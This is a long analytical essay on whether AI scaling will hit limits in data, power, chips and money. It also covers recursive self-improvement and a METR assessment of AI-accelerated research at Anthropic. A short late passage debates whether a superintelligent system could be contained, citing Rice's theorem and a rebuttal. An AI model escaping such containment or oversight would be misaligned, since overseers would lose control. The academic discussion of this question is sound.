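| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Nine months at most for the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency, the delay while signals travel between chips, is the most distant of these limits. Suppose a company spread one training run over data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Signals would take about 0.11 seconds to go round the loop for each update to the model, which would allow 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the size Epoch AI expected.

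### How much text is left?

Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that public human writing amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens. They adjusted this figure for text quality and for reuse, since training a model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it on new text. They forecast that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

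The Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁸, FLOP. The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if they grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size in 2028. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the 300-trillion-token stock.

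Images and video could add to the supply of training data, but nobody knows by how much. The internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image or second of video as worth 22 tokens of text, which adds 440 trillion tokens. But its researchers considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible, so the total could be anywhere from 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion. They also questioned how much video would help a model reason.

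The other substitute is synthetic data, meaning text written by models. A model can write a thousand solutions to a programming problem, and a program can test them and keep the ones that work. Epoch AI estimated that producing good synthetic data for a large training run would take about as much compute as the run itself, doubling the total. For a company whose compute grows fivefold a year, that means a delay of about five months. The estimate was speculative, because nobody had yet shown that the method worked for pretraining a leading model.

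Ilia Shumailov and colleagues raised a more serious worry in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours when given a passage about medieval church building.

Models collapse in this way because rare things disappear. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, one of them gold. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, repeats this until they have noted 100 colours, and then fills a new bag with balls of those colours. The new bag has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no gold ball, and if it has none, no later bag filled from it in the same way will have one either.

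Developers can avoid most of the damage from training on model output by keeping the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two approaches in a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times larger after ten. If each generation's output is added to all the earlier data, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with language models showed a similar difference. No company plans to throw away its human text, so Shumailov's experiment is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

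Checking the synthetic text is a harder problem. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Nearly a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Programs can check code and formal proofs far more strictly, but nobody has a program that reliably recognises good legal advice. Running out of human text would therefore slow progress less in mathematics and programming than in fields where only an experienced person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

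### Power is a question of waiting

In 2024 Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By September 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI had nearly reached the bottom of that range with Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

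The wider supply of data centres has also kept up. The 2024 study projected that total US data centre capacity would grow by about 15 per cent a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. That rate implies about 54 gigawatts by October 2026, and a column in The Indian Express that month put US capacity at 56. AI's share is growing much faster than the total. Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected* cites a figure of 29.6 gigawatts for AI data centres from Stanford's AI Index for 2026.

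Later forecasts for 2030 are of the same order of magnitude as the first. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes an April 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion, with power harder to get than chips or capital. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later forecast that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. But no company can use all its power for one run. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* divides AI's power use about equally between training, experiments and inference.

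The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting a few gigawatts to one place quickly. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years. But in 2024 a new plant waited about five years on average for a connection to the grid, a transmission line took about ten years, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, as xAI did when it brought gas turbines to its first Colossus data center in Memphis. Many others had the same idea, and by late 2025 the manufacturer GE Vernova had orders or reservations for nearly all the turbines it could build through 2028.

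Local opposition can delay a data centre for longer than engineering problems can. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. A company can build elsewhere or divide a training run between several sites, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model, so local refusals are more likely to delay large runs than to prevent them.

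### How fast can chip supply grow?

Chip supply has closely matched the 2024 forecast. Epoch AI expected manufacturers to make 30 to 100 per cent more AI chips each year, and each year's chips to be about 44 per cent faster than the previous year's. Together, those rates would make new computing capacity grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI has since measured growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

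Memory is one of the tightest parts of the supply chain. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data. Manufacturers have made more of it partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, but each gigabyte takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main producers, announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers. So far AI companies have been able to outbid buyers of laptops and phones, but outbidding them stops helping once there is little ordinary production left to convert.

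The leading developers can grow faster than chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share was 25 per cent and their use grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, while supply grows 2.5-fold, they would need 40 per cent of the total in 2026, 64 per cent in 2027 and more than all of it in 2028. If their use grows threefold a year, as OpenAI's spending has, they would not need more than the total until 2033. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip supply, which at the present rate would still be 2.5-fold a year.

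### What would the largest run of 2030 need?

Epoch AI based its power forecast on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. For a run of C FLOP in 2030 the calculation becomes:

power = 27 megawatts × (C ÷ 4 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4 × 2 × 3)

The last bracket contains three expected gains. Chips will do four times as much work per watt, using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones will double that, and training runs will last three times as long as Llama's 72 days, so fewer chips will have to work at once. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024, and a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, or eight times as much by 2030.

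The first row of the table starts from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and assumes fivefold growth a year. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Run in 2030 (FLOP) | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth, all gains arrive | 7.8 × 10²⁹ | 22 GW | $195 billion |
| Chips do no more work per watt than in 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁹ | 89 GW | $195 billion |
| The run lasts only 72 days | 7.8 × 10²⁹ | 66 GW | $590 billion |
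| Fourfold growth | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 5.8 GW | $51 billion |
| 2.5-fold growth | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.35 GW | $3 billion |

The growth rate matters most, because it compounds for six years. Cutting growth from fivefold to fourfold reduces the power needed almost as much as six years of chip improvements do. A forecaster who gets the growth rate slightly wrong will therefore be far off about 2030, even if she has studied power stations carefully.

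The costs in the table leave out networks, buildings and power plants. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the whole cluster in the fourfold case would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But a company keeps its chips after the run. If the chips last five years, the run in the first row would use up about $23 billion of their value and about $10 billion of electricity, at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

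Not all companies have kept to this path. With fivefold growth, the largest run of 2026 would have used about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than a tenth of that. Its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, so it evidently had better uses for the money than making every model as large as possible. Smaller runs are weak evidence that a company has hit a shortage.

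### Can revenue keep up with spending?

According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a yearly rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $640 billion a year in two years and exceed the output of the entire world economy within six. Growth therefore has to slow, regardless of the supply of chips or power.

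OpenAI's income is uncertain even for the recent past. On 29 September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. In October a columnist in The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had indicated a September figure closer to $50 billion. Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so the two reports imply sales of about $5.8 billion and $4.2 billion that month. Neither figure comes from audited accounts, and an opinion column is weak evidence for the lower one.

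Even the lower figure is large by 2024 standards. Epoch AI suggested that year that investors might pay for much larger training runs if models like GPT-5 earned over $20 billion in their first year. OpenAI's revenue has probably passed that mark, though it covers all the company's products.

Spending has grown even more, however. The leading US cloud companies expected to invest about $725 billion in 2026. If equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 per cent, that investment has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. If the companies invested the same amount every year, they would eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use and need about $950 billion a year. Not all of this equipment serves AI, but OpenAI's revenue, before any costs, would cover only a small part of the amount needed. An optimist can answer that the world's workers earn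 about $60 trillion a year, so AI would need to bring in the equivalent of only 1.6 per cent of their pay.

Lenders and investors were growing more careful by the autumn. The same column in The Indian Express cites a Goldman Sachs finding that most bonds the large cloud companies had issued in 2026 were trading below their issue price by the end of August. Firmus, a data-centre company backed by Nvidia, withdrew a share sale of nearly $5 billion in October after investors resisted its valuation. OpenAI and Anthropic had postponed their listings by then. At an industry conference in November, 80 per cent of respondents in an informal poll by Newcomer thought AI was in a bubble that was likely to deflate in 2027 or later.

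Falling computing prices let anyone training or using a model do more with the same budget, but can ruin a company with debts to repay. In a column carried by Hindustan Times, Andy Kessler points out that if prices fall by 90 per cent, customers must buy ten times as much to keep revenue level. He notes that comparable Chinese models already cost about 90 per cent less than some American ones, and expects many tasks to move to small models on people's own phones and computers. But Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

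Money could run out more suddenly than data, power or chips. Factories and power stations take years to build and then keep running, but investors can change their minds in a week. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend. A crash would not destroy the data centres, though. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, new owners bought fibre-optic cables cheaply and internet traffic kept growing. AI chips would be less useful to new owners because they become outdated within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades.

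### Has scaling reached its limits?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, published on 10 November 2026, attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling. One of the panel's conclusions, Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints". According to Constantin, the panel thinks that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Sara Hooker, one of the panel's twelve members, had already argued that scaling was dying slowly.

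The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", since the gains don't yet show in national statistics or company returns. That is a sound reason to doubt that spending can keep multiplying. But the phrase in Constantin's headline, "Running out of road", suggests something more final than the panel concluded. The panel did not forecast that AI would stop improving, and it concluded that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

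People who expect fast progress to continue can accept most of the panel's findings, because capability has kept rising while the method changed. Qazinform, citing the AI Index, reports that agents' success rate on real computer tasks rose from 12 per cent to about 66 per cent.

Better algorithms also make up for scarce compute. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, the same chips can do after a year what would have taken 2.8 times as many at the start. Effective compute combines this gain with growth in physical compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes 2.6 years. The same increase takes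 3.5 years if physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 6.6 years if it doesn't grow at all.

The last of these figures is probably too optimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested many of the field's innovations on small models. Together with others taken from published research, these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design increases with compute, so if compute stopped growing, some of the progress credited to algorithms would stop too.

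A shortage is still much more likely to slow the growth of compute than to end it. Suppose the largest training run grows fivefold a year until 2027 and then 2.5-fold a year, in line with present chip supply. It would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, an eighth of the figure in the first row of the earlier table, and would match that figure in 2032. A two-year delay would matter a great deal to a company that had borrowed against the earlier date, but much less to anyone asking whether AI will eventually reach a given level of capability.

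*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong essay, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after about 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Matching the increase in compute from the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. On this view, the remaining progress could take decades if the models of about 2030 lack the most important abilities and reinforcement learning mainly brings out skills that base models already have.

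## Would AI that improves AI escape diminishing returns?

A slowdown in compute would matter much less if AI systems took over the research that makes AI better. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). *The Singularity*, an online essay about the argument, also quotes his proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

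People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill report that some people mean any contribution by AI to its own improvement, while others mean AI improving itself entirely without people, or feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. AI already contributes to its own improvement, so the dispute is only about the stronger meanings.

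The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A better designer won't make faster progress if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. CITP, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a counter-example in which a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. On an imaginary scale, a machine of intelligence 1,000 would improve only 1.5 times as fast as a machine of intelligence 100. The machine would keep improving itself forever, but its intelligence would rise in nearly a straight line.

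### A growth equation for AI research

Economists approach the same question with an equation that Charles Jones, who later wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. In a simple form:

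growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort, λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. This last effect can be strong. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

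People had to supply the extra effort in the chip industry, but in AI research the effort, R, also depends on A, because better AI can do more of the work. If each doubling of A multiplies R by 2^ρ, growth speeds up when λρ is greater than β, holds steady when they are equal and slows when λρ is smaller.

Suppose the number of people and chips stays fixed, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before (so λ and β are both 1).

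| Effect of each doubling on research effort | Second doubling takes | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.5 | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months | 50 years |
| Multiplies it by 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| Multiplies it by 3 | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months | 35 months |

In the first row, AI helps to improve AI every time, yet progress fades. In the third, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into 36 months.

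No real system could do that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time each pass round the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. The twentieth doubling in the third row would take about four hours, but training a large model takes weeks or months. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. If four successive three-month generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would rise 1,024-fold in a year.

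An outsider might not notice when the feedback from AI improving AI becomes strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the growing difficulty of research to get a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles, and below 1 its effects die away. If the number is 0.9, an improvement worth 1 leads to others worth 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The total is 3.4 after three further cycles and can never exceed 10. If the number is 1.1, the total is 4.6 after three further cycles and grows without limit. Those early totals would be hard to tell apart in real data, and rapid progress can also come from other sources, such as more chips.

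### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They therefore assume, as in the table, that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must raise research effort by 1 per cent, so each point on the index must raise effort by about 15 per cent.

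Nobody has measured how much each point adds. Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when the benefit was still doubtful, and Claude Opus 4.8. That works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise effort about 1.5-fold, which is close to the first row of the table. They think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, but also that the benefit per point has been rising.

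The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, counting every stage of making a model. If that is right, the returns to research are about twice what they assumed, and the threshold falls from their 9 per cent to around 7. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining the largest models, would raise it to 18 per cent. METR's note concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out, and names the effect of better models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

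### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's part in its research more directly, and reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

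Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself a threshold for speed, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point and invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed key staff.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings METR published on 5 November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly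 twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure was uncertain.

Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The finding surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In an earlier survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave it 8 per cent.

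Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the 80 per cent figure.

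METR also explained why its estimate might be too high. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR worried that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade, and not to "messy" ones. Infobae adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

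Staff gave much larger estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports informal polls in which users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may not speed up a project that is waiting for a training run.

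Even if the doubling were real, its significance would depend on how much better the new model was. If the model was five points above Mythos 5, each point added about 15 per cent, the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated. If it was ten points above, each added only 7 per cent.

A year of faster progress doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose a company doubles its research effort in one step by adopting AI agents, and nothing else grows. The pace of progress doubles at first, but if the loop is as weak as in the first row of the table, each further doubling of efficiency cuts that pace by a quarter. It would be 1.5 times the original pace after one doubling and about 1.1 times after two.

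Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one. Cutting that stage's compute by 90% makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and cutting it to zero would only double the efficiency. The spurt ends unless AI can also improve the other stage.

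### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published six weeks before METR's report, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On that estimate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only 7 to 15 per cent, so each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the one before.

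Naam relies heavily on data from OpenAI, whose models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than he had expected from their coding scores. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the same relation continued, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. Naam adds that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with helping it maintain its pace, so some of AI's help may only be offsetting the growing difficulty of research.

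The number of experiments is a poor measure of research, however. If chips are scarce, a better AI researcher may run the same number of experiments but choose better ones. Tokens are an equally poor measure of AI's contribution, since a 124-fold rise from a low base may include a lot of routine coding. OpenAI's allocation of compute suggests that it finds the tokens useful. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But that allocation reflects what the company hopes to gain, and the actual gain may be small.

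Naam also argued that progress showed no sign of speeding up, but METR's report has made that claim out of date for Anthropic. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

The index has no natural unit, which also weakens any argument from its trend but doesn't affect the loop condition. Doubling the number of points for a given gain in efficiency halves the amount each point adds to research effort, so the product of the two stays the same. This objection therefore weakens Naam's reading of the trend more than his estimate of a weak loop.

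Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Once AI could do all of the research, each doubling of software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Based on past software progress and the number of people it took, they judge that software gains would probably outpace the growing effort needed to find them.

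In *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson told Transformer that the top human researchers behind the biggest AI innovations may number only in the "double digits". He thinks replacing them with thousands or millions of AI copies could bring a thousand-fold leap in capabilities in one year. Transformer also cites interviews in which AI researchers estimated a much smaller possible speedup, between two and 20 times.

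The feedback loop could be weak now and strong later. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the research and people still need as long as before to do the rest. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. If the human part shrinks to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times, and with no human part it disappears. Measuring how much AI helps as an assistant therefore can't establish what full automation would do. Naam thinks diminishing returns would remain even then, and his second essay explains why millions of AI researchers might achieve less than we would expect from their number.

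### What would a billion agents add?

In that essay, Naam distinguishes between kinds of diminishing returns. When returns are linear, twice as many agents do twice as much. When output grows as a power of the number of agents, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents if the power is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. When returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount to output, and some results flatten even faster.

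He accepts that agents working in parallel get through many separate problems faster. On harder problems, he finds that the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. The models that predict an explosion assume far more. In Eth and Davidson's example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Written as growth from a single agent, the assumptions compare as follows, if each doubling in the logarithmic case adds as much as one agent achieves alone:

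| Assumption | 100 agents achieve | A billion agents achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 570 times as much | 2.5 trillion times as much |
| Linear returns | 100 times as much | A billion times as much |
| Logarithmic returns | 7.6 times as much | 31 times as much |

In OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, 10,000 agents did about 100 years of one agent's work in under four days. Naam points out that no one can tell from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 100 agents and see how far they got.

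Naam's measure of success on hard problems is questionable, because a test score can't exceed 100 per cent and its curve has to flatten near the top. If more agents raise a score from 90 to 99 per cent, they add only nine points but remove nine tenths of the failures. AI research may also depend less on the hardest problems than he supposes. If most progress comes from thousands of modest improvements, agents that work through them quickly could be enough to sustain it. Naam expects a self-sustaining loop to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, but nobody yet knows whether it will.

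The experiments may also be a poor guide to future agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many teams of agents rely on elaborate prompts for coordination, and predicted that developers would train agents to cooperate instead. Agents trained this way could work together better than those in the experiments. Naam agrees that the data are thin and that returns may improve. Noah Smith, the economist who published both essays on his blog, finds the reasoning cogent but remains agnostic. He doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not an explosion occurs.

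Some research can't run in parallel, however well the agents cooperate. If each of 20 experiments takes two weeks and depends on the result of the last, the series takes 40 weeks whether one agent works on it or a million do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual models leave out this limit. Forecasters need to know both how fast research effort will grow and how fast people and AI will learn to use more of it in parallel. Epoch AI still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, but thinks the usual forecasts of its timing are incomplete.

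### Can research speed up without more chips?

An AI researcher needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas, so a million new AI researchers would all need a share of the chips used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce released models.

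How much they could achieve depends on how easily research labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour, L, and compute for experiments, E, matter equally. A common formula for research effort is:

R = (½L^r + ½E^r)^(1/r), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows but the supply of chips for experiments doesn't.

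| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces experiments easily) | 30 times the effort | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 (labour replaces them poorly) | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the model. Results from the first suggested labour could replace compute. The second accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, and its results suggested labour could not replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

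People who expect an explosion can reply that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Better researchers can also learn more from small tests. But small tests can mislead, because some techniques, like the transformer, help much more at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases.

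They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that need huge amounts of compute because they expected to have it. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed supply.

METR saw no evidence that a lack of compute for experiments, or any other significant bottleneck, would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident in this assessment because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

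Even if labour is a poor substitute for experiments, research need not stall. In the last row of the table, effort can't rise above twice its old level while the number of chips stays fixed, but it rises again whenever that number grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If compute for experiments grew at that rate, research effort would too. With the return to research that they assume, so would algorithmic efficiency, which is slightly faster than the yearly tripling they estimate for recent years.

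## What might greater capability still be unable to do?

However fast AI improves, it won't be able to solve some problems, because no computer program can. Alan Turing found the best-known one in 1936. Suppose a checker could read any program and always tell correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A programmer could then write a program, Contrary, that reads another program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when reading its own text, and does the opposite of the checker's answer. When Contrary reads its own text, it stops if the answer is that it will run forever, and runs forever if the answer is that it will stop. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

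Henry Rice later proved that for nearly every question about how programs behave, including whether a program will ever do harm, no single method can give the right answer for all programs. Some researchers concluded that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligent system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but engineers study particular programs. They have proved, for example, that an operating system does what its designers specified.

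Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet schoolchildren can prove Pythagoras' theorem. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that finding proofs is inherently hard for machines. The argument assumes that the difficulty of the general problem accurately measures the difficulty of mathematicians' work. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 count against that assumption. Mathematicians don't pick statements at random, and the ones they care about may be much easier than the hardest.

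These theorems limit people too, unless human thought can do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it can. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Penrose argues that mathematicians can still see that such statements are true. But they can be sure of this only if they know the rules are consistent, and experts have been wrong about that. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

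### Does a theorem rule out human-like AI?

Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so steeply with its size that large cases can't be solved in practice. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

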